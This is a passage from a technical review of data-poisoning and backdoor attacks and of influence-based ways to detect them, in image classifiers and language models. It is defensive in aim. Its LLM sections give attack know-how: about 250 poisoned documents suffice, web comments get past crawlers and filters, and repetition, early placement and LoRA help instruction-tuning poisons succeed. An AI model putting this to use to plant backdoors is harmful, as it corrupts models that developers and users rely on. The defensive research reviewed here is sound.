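Hammoudeh and Lowd connect their score, GAS, to training randomness. An attacker can only give the poisons high influence on average, so an ideal detector would estimate that average over many trained networks. GAS instead uses the checkpoints of one run, which takes less compute. This substitute was excellent on the task with the zeros, although it could easily have been poor because all the checkpoints come from the same starting weights. The result of 0.977 had a spread of only 0.001 over the 30 networks, compared with 0.260 for ordinary checkpoint TracIn. Much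 of the apparent randomness in influence was evidently variation in gradient length.

The correction also helps find influential groups of training images when nobody has poisoned the data. For five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images that each score ranked as most influential on one test image, then fine-tuned 20 networks on the rest. Removing the images chosen by the rescaled scores raised the error on that test image at least as much as removing those chosen by the original scores, whatever share of the data they removed.

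### Which input is under attack?

All of this assumes that the defender already suspects the right prediction, which is unlikely in a case like the dog-and-bird attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also propose finding the target by comparing how influence is distributed over the training set for different test inputs.

For an ordinary test image, most training images have little influence and very few have a lot. Their GAS scores roughly follow a normal distribution. For an attacked image, the poisons form a separate cluster far out on the positive side, which gives the distribution a heavy upper tail. The procedure, called FIT, measures this tail:

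1. For each test input under review, compute the GAS scores of all training examples, using the label that the model predicts.
2. Subtract the median from each score and divide by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. (An ordinary standard deviation would not do, because the poisons themselves would inflate it.)
3. Take the score in a fixed place near the top, for example the tenth highest.
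4. Rank the test inputs by this number and investigate those with the highest values.

With 10,000 training examples and a perfectly normal distribution, the tenth highest standardised score would be about 3.1. If 50 poisons had scores around 8, the tenth highest would be at least about 8, and the target would stand out. Using the tenth highest score instead of the highest prevents a single odd training image from triggering a false alarm, but makes attacks with fewer than ten poisons much harder to detect.

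After FIT has identified a target, the defender removes the training examples with the most extreme influence scores for that target and retrains. If the model still gives the target the suspect label, the defender recomputes the scores and repeats the process, lowering the cutoff if necessary.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both steps on four published attacks. One adds a short burst of white noise to recordings of spoken digits, so that the model classifies each one as the next digit up. Another uses one bright pixel, four pixels or faint noise as a trigger in CIFAR-10 photographs. A third plants sentences in labelled sentiment data, so that a language model with 125 million weights misclassifies a chosen phrase. The last is Convex Polytope, the clean-label attack that surrounds the target with poisons. The sound and image backdoors attacked networks trained from random weights, while Convex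 Polytope attacked a pretrained network during fine-tuning.

The table gives the results of removal with GAS, starting from a randomly chosen target.

| Attack | Poisons | Success rate before | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% of about 3,000 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 150 of 10,000 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
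| Text poisoning | 50 of about 67,400 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Convex Polytope | 50 of 25,000 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

In the text attack, the defence removed nearly all of the 50 poisons and only about 13 of more than 67,000 clean sentences (about 0.02%). An earlier defence designed specifically against Convex Polytope had removed 4.3% of the clean data on average.

After removal, the attack's success rate on the analysed target was zero in all four cases. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that this means little, because the procedure continues until the target no longer gets the attacker's label. The success rate on inputs that the procedure did not analyse is a better test. After the defender ran the procedure on a single triggered recording, the speech backdoor worked on 4.7% of all targets instead of 100%. The image backdoor's success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, or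 to 6.7% when the defender rescaled each layer separately.

Convex Polytope has only one target, so no such check is possible, and about 17 of the 50 poisons remain in the data. The procedure stops once one retrained network labels the target correctly. Because the same poisons can succeed with one seed and fail with another, one correct network is weak evidence that the remaining poisons are harmless.

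FIT found the targets almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack. For Convex Polytope, it usually put the true target at the top of its list. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried simpler methods for comparison, such as flagging the inputs on which the model was most or least certain, but none worked consistently well. Only one, the distance from an input to its nearest training examples, came close to FIT, and only on the image backdoor.

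The tests cover only attacks that succeeded. If the poisons fail in a given run, the model gives the target its true label, and the poisons would not be expected to score highly for that label. FIT would probably detect nothing unusual, even though training on the same data again could produce a compromised model. The four attacks also don't include gradient matching, which maximises the cosine between the target's gradient and the poisons' summed gradient. GAS measures something similar, so it might find these poisons, but they may score lower individually because the attack aligns only their sum. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested attackers who know about the defence, a case that belongs with the limits of detection.

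### Searching for a backdoor without a suspect prediction

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) look for poisoned examples using only the training set. They first argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack.

To show why, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. A model trained on these images is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears in a picture of something else. The hats work as a trigger, yet the training images are plausible and correctly labelled, so nothing in them distinguishes an attack from a collection in which many cats happen to wear hats. ImageNet contains such a trigger even without tampering: adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model classify it as "tennis ball". A detector that flags every pattern able to change predictions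 in this way would flag much of what the model has properly learned.

This argument rests on examples and doesn't prove that detection is impossible. It also considers only evidence in the data themselves, and a defender who knows who supplied each image has other evidence. It does show that a defender has to specify what makes a poison different. For instance, a defender who checks whether labels match pictures is assuming that the attacker used false labels.

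Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. To define its strength, they consider networks trained on random subsets of the data. Let $m(z;S)$ be the margin by which a network trained on the subset $S$ prefers the correct label of $z$ in the dataset, which for a poison is the attacker's label. For images $z$ that have the feature but are not in $S$, let

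$$g(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[m(z;S)\;\big|\;S\text{ contains exactly }k\text{ images with the feature}\big]$$

The strength at $k$ is the gain from one more such image, $g(k+1)-g(k)$. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network a lot with that breed, while one more picture containing grass hardly helps it with grass.

The assumption is natural because networks trained without any poisons should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, so $g(0)$ is low. If the attack works, $g$ is high when all the poisons are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the method measures the curve only near the number of poisons that a random subset contains, and the curve may be flat there.

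### One hundred thousand networks

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 for each attack, in most cases each on a random half of the images. They then fitted a linear model to the results, called a datamodel:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(z;S)\big]\approx\sum_{i\in S}w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training image $i$ raises the margin on image $z$. It is a form of expected influence that uses the margin instead of the loss and averages over random subsets as well as training randomness.

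Training on random subsets requires far fewer runs than leaving out one image at a time, because every network contributes to the estimate for every image. With 100,000 random halves, about 50,000 networks were trained on any given image and 50,000 were not. In the earlier invented example, an image changed the mean loss by 0.01, while the loss had a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. With 50,000 runs on each side, the standard error would be about 0.0013, so even this small effect would be clear. In practice, differences between the subsets add further variation. This method also measures the effect of adding an image to half the data, which may differ from its effect in the full set.

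The poisons should now reveal themselves by supporting one another. Every image with the red square and the label "0" helps the network give that label to the others. For a group $G$ of $q$ images among $n$, the strength of their shared feature is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{z\in G}\Big[\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in G}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-q}\sum_{i\notin G}w_{z,i}\Big]$$

The bracket compares the average influence of the group's members on $z$ with the average influence of everything else. If the trigger is strong enough and the linear model is accurate enough, the set of poisoned examples provably has the highest value of any group of the same size.

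Finding that group exactly is infeasible, and the defender doesn't know its size. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start from a random group and repeatedly swap one image in it for one outside it, each time choosing the swap that raises the value most, until no swap helps. They do this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. An image's score depends on how often it ended up in the group, and the defender removes the 10% of images with the highest scores.

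They tested eight settings, four with false labels and four with correct ones. Before searching for the poisons, they checked the assumption by giving the formula the true set of poisons. They report the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores above a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for a useless score. This probability was at least 97% in seven settings but only 60.9% in the other, where false-label poisons made up 5% of the data.

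That failure is another case of masking. The dataset had 2,500 poisons, so a random half held about 1,250, which was enough for the backdoor to work in every network. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the images and about 750 poisons, raised the figure to 99.3%. A defender who doesn't know how many poisons there are would have to try several subset sizes and train many networks for each.

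The search, which isn't told which examples are poisoned, scored between 74.4% and 95.5%. Removing the examples it found still worked in all eight settings. Without a defence, networks labelled between 11% and 76% of triggered test images correctly, and after removal they labelled 83% to 85% correctly. Even in the setting with a score of 74.4%, accuracy on these images rose from 50% to 84%. This is probably because the defender only has to find enough poisons to stop the backdoor from working.

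Clean accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 points, probably because the defence discards so much clean data. When 1.5% of the images are poisons, removing the top 10% discards at least 4,250 of the clean images, or nearly 9%. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed less than 1% of the clean examples in their main tests, but they had a target they could use to decide when to stop.

An earlier defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did better than the datamodel method on both clean and triggered images in six of the eight settings. It assumes that poisons do not improve accuracy on clean data. That assumption is least plausible in the other two settings, where the attacker only added a trigger to correctly labelled images, so the poisons were still useful examples of their class. There the datamodel method, which used 100,000 trainings, scored higher on triggered images, with 84.0% against 82.3% at 5% poisons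 and 84.7% against 71.3% at 10%. None of the eight settings included poisons aimed at a single target, and such poisons need not share any pattern.

### Watching influence collapse

The most recent of the four methods again starts from a suspect prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Influence* that even modern influence estimates such as EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisons that caused it. Their method needs one affected test input and no knowledge of the attack. It looks for training examples that lose their influence on that input when the input changes, rather than those with high influence on it.

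The defender transforms the input in a way that breaks its connection with the poisons but has little effect on its relation to clean data. With $\tau$ for the transformation, the quantity of interest is the change in influence:

$$\Delta(z)=\mathcal{I}\big(z,\tau(z')\big)-\mathcal{I}(z,z')$$

A large negative value marks a likely poison. Li and colleagues call such a fall influence collapse.

The change in an example's influence after the transformation can identify a poisoned example better than the influence score itself. As an invented example, suppose a model classifies a stop sign containing the trigger as "speed limit". A poisoned example has an influence of 8 on this prediction, and an ambiguous clean photograph with a large gradient has an influence of 9, so ranking by score puts the clean photograph first. If the transformation spoils the trigger, the poisoned example's influence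 may drop to 1, while the clean photograph's drops only to 8.5. The changes are −7 and −0.5, so the poisoned example now stands out.

Subtraction is another way to deal with clean examples that score highly on almost everything. It may also cancel some of the peculiarities of a single network, because both scores come from the same weights. But it does not enlarge the gradient of a poisoned example that the network has learned very well, and if that example's score was tiny to begin with, it can't fall much. Rescaling the gradients addresses that problem more directly.

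The method depends on the choice of transformation. Covering the corner of the picture removes a trigger placed there, but a defender who knows nothing about the attack doesn't know which part of the picture to cover. The transformation also must not change the picture so much that ordinary training images lose their influence.

After detection, the defender still has to remove the poisons' effect from the model. The most direct way is to delete the suspected examples and retrain. Unlearning algorithms try to reach a similar result with less computation by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. According to Li and colleagues, traditional unlearning often has difficulty removing the effect of poisons, particularly when the defender has identified only a few of the affected examples. Missed poisons matter even when the identified ones are removed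 perfectly. In the toy model of a visible trigger, the backdoor needed more than 50 poisons to survive the penalty on large weights, so if the attacker planted 100 and the defender deletes 40, the other 60 still produce a working backdoor.

Li and colleagues tested the method against three attacks on image classifiers, using three datasets and five unlearning strategies, and compared it with five other detection methods. It led to the best unlearning in every setting, but a method can outperform the others and still leave some poisoned examples in the data.

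### What each method needs

| Method | Starting point | Main assumption | Training runs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karthikeyan and Søgaard | triggered test images | poisons have the highest average scores | 20 separate runs | 20 trainings, then scores from each network |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | a list of test inputs to check | only an attacked input has many extreme scores | checkpoints of one run | a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, and retraining |
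| Khaddaj and colleagues | the training set alone | the trigger is the strongest feature of its size | 100,000 runs on random subsets | the trainings |
| Li and colleagues | one affected input | a transformation breaks only the poisons' influence | the model under investigation | scores before and after the transformation, and unlearning or retraining |

The results do not allow a ranking of the four methods, because the attacks, datasets and measures of success differ. The methods also need vastly different amounts of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd can reuse the training gradients for every test input they check, and for a large model they first screen all inputs with a single checkpoint and apply the full method only to the most suspicious tenth. Khaddaj and colleagues train 100,000 networks, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large model. However, their method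 needs neither a complaint from a user nor a list of inputs to check.

Whether a defender needs several training runs depends on what they want to find out. A defender who wants to know why one particular model misread a sign should look for the examples that mattered in the training run that produced that model and, unlike an attacker, already has that run. This may be why scores from a single run did so well in the tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd.

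Training one network is not enough to tell a defender whether a dataset is safe to train on. In the gradient-matching experiment where the victims used augmentation and the attacker had not allowed for it, about two thirds of the victims gave the target some label other than the attacker's. A defender who trained one such network would probably find no suspect prediction to trace, even though the next seed might produce one. Averaging over many runs would show that the poisons push the target towards the attacker's label, because it also counts their effect in runs where the attack fails. After removing suspected poisons, the defender also has to retrain with several seeds and check the target each time to know that the remaining data are harmless.

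## Do these attacks and defences work on language models?

Most of the attacks and defences described so far involve image classifiers, which researchers can train hundreds of times. A language model predicts the next token of a text, and its developer trains it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions of tokens or more, mostly web text. In instruction tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses. Further stages often follow, for example to make its answers safer.

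A developer may complete only one pretraining run of a large model, so poisons that work in half of all runs would give the attacker a 50% chance of success. Poisons in the pretraining data must also keep their effect through the later stages of training. MetaPoison used 24 small image networks as surrogates, but an ordinary attacker can't train 24 full-size language models.

Most attacks on language models don't use surrogate models, which saves compute. Their poisons repeat one simple association, as visible triggers do in image data, and most models trained on them will probably learn it. Fine-tuning is easier to attack than pretraining because victims often start from a public model. The attacker then knows the starting weights, except for any small set of new weights the victim adds.

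### A number of documents, not a share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a backdoor took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents across models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, pretrained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues, who build on this result, put the number at 250. Researchers usually state a poison budget as a share of the training data, and the same number of documents was a 43 times smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest. If models needed a fixed share of poisons instead, attacks would get harder as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues also found that the number needed stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning.

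The toy model of a visible trigger suggests one possible reason. It had 10,000 training examples, 100 of them poisons, and the weight on the trigger rose by about 0.05 per epoch. With a million examples but the same 100 poisons, batch size and learning rate, each step would raise the weight a hundredth as much on average, but an epoch would have a hundred times as many steps, so the rise per epoch would be the same. The effect of one pass over the data would then depend on the number of poisons rather than their share.

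If the toy model is instead trained until a penalty on large weights balances the push from the poisons, the threshold is a constant share of the data. It was 50 poisons in 10,000 examples, and would be 5,000 in a million. Pretraining often makes about one pass over most of its data, so it is closer to the toy model's single-pass case. But the analogy is loose, because clean text can weaken what a deep network has learned from the poisons.

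Models of different sizes can't start from the same weights, so a number of poisoned documents that works on models from 600 million to 13 billion weights is unlikely to depend on a particular random seed. Because the number holds across sizes, an attacker can also use a small, cheap model to estimate how many documents a large one would need.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents applies to backdoors. It does not show how many documents it would take to change a model's answers without a trigger, or whether the planted behaviour survives later training. It also measures how easily a model learns a planted response, not how much harm that response could do.

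### Poisons that a crawler has to collect first

An attacker on the open web faces another kind of chance before training begins. Graf and colleagues studied one who posts comments under web pages without knowing which pages a crawler will collect or which the developer's filters will keep. If $c$ stands for the outcome of data collection, $D_c$ for the clean data collected and $S_c(P)$ for the poisons that survive, the attacker's problem becomes

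$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{c,\xi}\Big[L\big(z';\theta(D_c\cup S_c(P),\xi)\big)\Big]$$

so the poisons have to work on average over both collection and training.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a poisoned comment gets through, using pages from the Common Crawl archive and the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They inserted the text into stored copies of pages, not live sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Conversion to plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 0.13%.

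At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The calculation assumes that a page with one short poisoned comment is as effective as a document from the backdoor experiments, so it may underestimate how many pages an attacker would need.

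Poisoned pages do not survive collection independently, because one developer's pipeline processes all of them. If they did, 190,000 attempts would give about 250 poisoned documents with a standard deviation of only 16, so chance during collection would hardly matter. But a developer who removes comments before extracting the text would remove every poison at once. Posting on more pages does not protect the attacker against an unexpected pipeline, just as using more copies of one architecture did not help gradient matching against a different architecture.

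Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from poisons made of unnatural strings but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A backdoor triggered by an odd string of characters would probably not survive rewriting. Advertisements were no use to the attacker because their text did not appear in the stored pages.

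### What the poisons do to the model

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of such comments by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens of text per weight. They mixed in short texts that favoured one of two names, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring Boeing than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so in 52% to 55% of cases, averaged over three pairs of names.

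Larger models were trained on more data, so the same share of poison meant more poisoned text. Converting the shares into token counts gives a rough test of whether the amount of poisoned text or its share of the training data matters when there is no trigger.

| Model size | Share of poisoned tokens | Poisoned tokens, approximately | Rise in preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
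| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects on the models with 65 million and 709 million weights, although the larger one had 11 times as much training data. The amount of poison therefore seems to predict the effect better than its share of the training data does, but the last two rows fit this pattern less well.

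Instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the rise, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a rise of 2.6 points. Clean models of different sizes differed by up to five points after the same tuning, so the 2.6-point rise may not be a real effect.

Backdoors may last longer. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors planted during pretraining persisted through fine-tuning and safety training. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning data do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

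### What makes instruction-tuning poisons succeed

Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so a handful of poisons makes up a larger share. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 public models with 2 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisons. The poisons had no special trigger. Each was a response to one kind of request, such as writing a poem from a title, and contained content the attacker wanted to spread, such as the word "Guatemala". The attack succeeded on a new request of that kind if the model's response included the planted content.

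On requests for poems, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all models and 16 versions. The best version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. On average, the planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses to other kinds of request, and scores on standard tests changed by about one point. So ordinary testing would miss the attack, as it did with the misclassified bird.

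Attacks succeeded much more often when each poison mentioned the word more times. With one fixed word, five mentions gave 57.7% success and one mention gave 26.0%. Longer responses were harder to poison, with success falling from 33.7% at about 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues suggest that a long text dilutes the signal. In a further test that supports this, placing the word in the first fifth of a long response raised success with a planted year from 13.2% to 45.6%.

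An attacker can also plant a category instead of a single word. Ten poisons that contained seven different years led models to use an average of 39 different years, and 82% of the years in the outputs had not appeared in the poisons. The models had evidently learned to add a year of the right kind rather than copy one from the poisons. A defender who searched the training data for the exact years in suspicious outputs would therefore fail to trace most of them to the poisons. The same approach failed with people's names, where the success rate was 12.7% and models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen.

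Model size had no significant effect, but the training method did. Average success was 43.1% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and 4.7% when all the weights were trained. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to LoRA concentrating the poisons' signal in fewer directions, but LoRA training also used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the gap. Training the models to predict the requests as well as the responses lowered success from 38.6% to 17.7%, perhaps because the requests then supplied part of the gradient.

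Sun and colleagues generated three sets of outputs from each fine-tuned model, which measures randomness in generating the text but not in training. They also repeated the experiment with three data seeds on three of the models. The standard deviation between seeds was below seven points, and the ranking of the attack versions did not change. A difference as large as the one between one mention and five is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The spread between seeds is also far smaller than the spread between sets of poisons in *Pick Your Poison*.

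### Ranking the fine-tuning data by influence

Panda and colleagues tested whether f-INE, their influence score based on a hypothesis test, could find poisons in instruction-tuning data. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden to LIMA, a public collection of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it with LoRA. They did the same with examples about abortion. Negative answers to ten two-choice questions on each topic rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with a model trained on clean LIMA.

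They then ranked the training examples by their influence on the answers to those questions. Averaged over three training runs, f-INE put more than 60% of the Biden poisons in the top 20% of the ranking. LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, put 44% there. Both did better than a random ranking, which would put 20% there.

Neither result is good enough for a defender to just delete the highest-ranked examples. For example, if 50 of 1,000 examples were poisons and f-INE ranked 30 of them in the top fifth, deleting those 200 examples would remove 170 clean ones and leave 20 poisons behind.

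LESS and f-INE both compare gradients at 100 checkpoints. LESS averages the similarities, while f-INE compares their whole distribution with and without the example. The fuller comparison helped detect one subtle poison, a story about Biden's childhood that ended with doubts about his sincerity. The similarities with and without the story had nearly the same average, so LESS gave it a score of 0.04. But only one distribution had a long tail of high values, and because of this difference f-INE scored the story 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%.

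Panda and colleagues also report that f-INE's scores varied less between runs. For each example, they divided the standard deviation of its score over three seeds by the size of its mean score. The average ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. This comparison probably overstates f-INE's advantage, because an example with a mean score near zero has a very high ratio even if its score barely moves. LESS can easily produce such scores, but f-INE is less likely to because it tries many thresholds and keeps the result furthest from zero. f-INE's better ranking of the poisons is stronger evidence, although it also comes from only three runs.

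The defender in this test already knew which topic to ask about. This requires less knowledge than having the exact target image, but a model trained on text from many sources could be biased on any of thousands of topics.

### Reversing the sentiment of the test

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) tried to find poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples and labelled those examples positive. The model fine-tuned on this data was T5-small, a small language model.

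The defender uses EK-FAC to compute each training example's influence on a set of test sentences, then reverses the sentiment of the sentences and computes it again. Let $z$ be a training example, $z'$ a test sentence and $\tau$ the reversal. For an ordinary example, $\mathcal{I}(z,z')$ and $\mathcal{I}(z,\tau(z'))$ should have opposite signs, because the example supports one sentiment and opposes the other. A poisoned example has taught the model to react to the trigger name, which is still in the reversed sentence, so its influence should be strong and keep its sign. Delta-Influence instead uses a transformation that breaks the trigger and leaves most of the meaning unchanged.

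A single reversal worked badly. Of the 653 examples it flagged, 23 (3.5%) were poisons. Choosing at random would have done nearly as well, since 2% of the data were poisons. The test also used the sentences with the highest concentration of the trigger words, which a defender could not have picked without knowing about the attack.

Li therefore combined six transformations of three kinds: replacing words, rephrasing sentences and changing the grammar. In a test on 1,000 film-review sentences with about 33 poisons, one rule flagged examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation. It found 91% of the poisons with no false alarms. Another rule flagged the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations. It found all the poisons, but a third of the examples it flagged were clean.

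These are large improvements, but the explanation is less convincing. The single-reversal test flags examples as poisoned if their influence stays the same, while the variance rule flags them if their influence varies widely. Li argues that different transformations interact with the trigger in different ways, whereas the influence of clean examples reverses consistently. However, some transformations, such as paraphrasing, do not reverse the sentiment, so the influence of clean examples should also vary. The improvement may also come partly from easier data, because the single-reversal test covered several tasks and the combined test covered only film reviews.

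Two tests on other models were less encouraging. In one, on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the full method needed too much memory, so Li ranked examples by influence alone. This found all the poisons but flagged about 85% of the dataset. Poisons made up 5% of the data, so the precision was only 5.9%.

Li altered 1% of the training examples in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to give the answer "James Bond always wins," and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the result. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisons, but only 15 of the top 100 were. When Li removed those 100 and retrained, the planted answer disappeared. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 poisons should have remained. Removing 15 may have left too few for the attack to work, or the retrained model may, by chance, not have learned the backdoor. Distinguishing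 these explanations would take several retrainings.

### Influence as a first filter

Another option is to use influence scores only to choose which examples to inspect. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applied this to nine summarization models, including LLaMA-3-8B. Each attack altered summaries in the fine-tuning data by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or adding a demographic bias.

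The defence estimates each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and selects the 20% with the largest influence, positive or negative. It then checks each selected example for the four kinds of alteration. One check compares the sentiment of a document with that of its summary. The defence doesn't require an example of the model misbehaving, but its checks must suit the attack.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth contained 71% to 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack. So 36% to 43% of the examples in that fifth were poisons, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. The checks raised precision to between 86% and 96%, so they contributed much of the final accuracy, but they were written for the same four attacks used in the test.

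Thota and Nilizadeh report that the whole procedure finds 84% to 94% of the poisons. In every case this is higher than the share of poisons that reached the checks, so it can't be the share of all the poisons. If it means that the checks caught 84% to 94% of the poisons in the top fifth, the procedure finds 60% to 80% of all the poisons. When the attacker spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, the reported figure fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

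The defence then adjusts the weights to raise the model's loss on the detected poisons. This removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases and hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Deleting the detected examples and retraining removed it in all cases and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for the adjustment. Retraining therefore seems better for these small training sets, though for larger models it took several hours, while the adjustment took about eight minutes.

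### How many training runs support these results?

| Study | Stage | What the main results cover |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | pretraining, then instruction tuning | five model sizes and three pairs of names |
| Sun and colleagues | instruction tuning | 12 models, with three data seeds on three of them |
| Panda and colleagues | instruction tuning | three training seeds on one model |
| Li | instruction tuning | six transformations, mostly on one small model |
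| Thota and Nilizadeh | fine-tuning for summaries | nine models, six datasets and several dataset sizes |

Of the three detection tests, only Panda and colleagues' measures how the scores change when training is repeated on the same poisoned data. Li reports a low spread between kinds of transformation, not between training runs. Thota and Nilizadeh cover many more models and datasets, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain their averages. But averages over different datasets do not show how often the filter would miss the poisons if training were repeated on the same dataset.

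### Searching the pretraining data

All three detection methods were tested on fine-tuning data, so the results are weak evidence about how well they would detect poisons planted in pretraining. They would also need far more compute on pretraining data. Pretraining computes the gradient of each document about once, so computing it again at one checkpoint takes roughly as much compute as the original run. Doing this at 100 checkpoints, the number f-INE used, would take about as much as 100 runs.

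The ranking would also have to be far more precise. At 1,000 tokens per document, a set of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 million documents, so 250 poisons would be about one document in a million. Even if all of them ranked in the top 0.01%, they would be mixed with more than 25,000 clean documents. Keeping the top fifth, which was useful for a few thousand summaries, would leave 52 million documents to check.

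Defenders can reduce the computation needed by calculating influence only for documents that share words with the suspicious prompt and answer. Li describes how the AI company Anthropic used this filter, along with EK-FAC and other shortcuts, to compute influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. The filter would probably keep poisons that contain a visible trigger, if the defender has a prompt containing that trigger. It could easily discard the poisons in *Winter Soldier*, which taught a model to associate a secret prompt with a secret response without containing either.

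## When does detection by influence fail, and what else limits a poison's influence?

Influence scores found most of the poisons in several tests, but in those tests the defender usually knew of a wrong prediction, the poisons had a strong effect, and the model was small enough to train repeatedly. Detection gets harder when any of these conditions is missing. A defender can also choose a training method that limits the influence of a few examples, which works without finding the poisons.

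### No bad prediction to start from

Most influence-based detectors need a suspect prediction, which the defender may never find if the attack targets a single photograph. A known poison is not always a good substitute. Li and colleagues tested this with Delta-Influence, their method that looks for training examples that lose their influence when a test input changes. Against gradient-matching poisons on CIFAR-10, starting from the misclassified test image (the target) found 19.4% of the poisons, and the attack stopped working after retraining without the flagged images. Starting from a poison in the training set found only 8.4%, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, both starting points were good enough. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the poisons affecting one another less than they jointly affect the target. However, some methods don't need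 the target. The SAGE defence of Han and colleagues starts from two confirmed poisons and reduced the success of gradient matching to 5% or less.

Defenders can also search for the bad prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare the distribution of influence across many test inputs, but this finds a target only if it is among those inputs. Khaddaj and colleagues search only the training set for a strong shared pattern, which poisons aimed at a single photograph may not have. Li and colleagues suggest testing a model for misbehaviour before anyone relies on it. Testers would still have to find the trigger or the target, and a single photograph is much harder to find than an obvious trigger.

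Detection is more precise when it uses several bad predictions. Li and colleagues put a patch trigger and false labels on 10% of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When they used one misclassified test image, 49.0% of the examples they flagged were poisons. This share rose to 66.7% with five images and 67.2% with ten.

### Weak poisons and unusual clean examples

In an earlier invented example, a group of poisons lowered the mean adversarial loss by 4.5. If the group contained 500 poisons whose contributions were equal and additive, each would have an influence of 0.009. A clean image with an influence of 0.01 would rank above all of them.

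How evenly the effect is spread across the poisons depends on the attack. Li and colleagues tested a "frequency trigger", a faint pattern that covers the whole image, and found that retraining removed the backdoor only if the defender had deleted nearly all the poisons. A backdoor triggered by a visible patch was easier to remove, although earlier work they cite found that deleting a random half of the poisons was not enough.

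Gradient matching gave the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues flagged about 97 of the 500 poisons. The attack never succeeded when they retrained without the flagged images, but always succeeded when they removed the other 403 poisons instead. They conclude that a few poisons have nearly all the effect, which is surprising because gradient matching optimises the combined gradient of the whole group.

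Only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisons, so the defender also deleted about 2,800 clean images in the first test and none in the second. Some of those clean images may have helped push the target towards the attacker's label, which could also explain the difference between the tests. Removing only the 97 poisons and retraining would show whether they are responsible.

When a poison's effect is spread across many examples, the best defence is to score groups of examples instead of single ones, as Khaddaj and colleagues do. This makes the search much larger.

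Clean examples can also be highly influential for good reasons. If a dataset contains one photograph of a rare breed of dog, the model may depend on that photograph to recognise the breed. Its leave-one-out influence may be higher than that of any one of 50 near-identical poisons, because no other image can replace it. Deleting the photograph would harm the model on inputs for which it has little data, but would barely change average accuracy.

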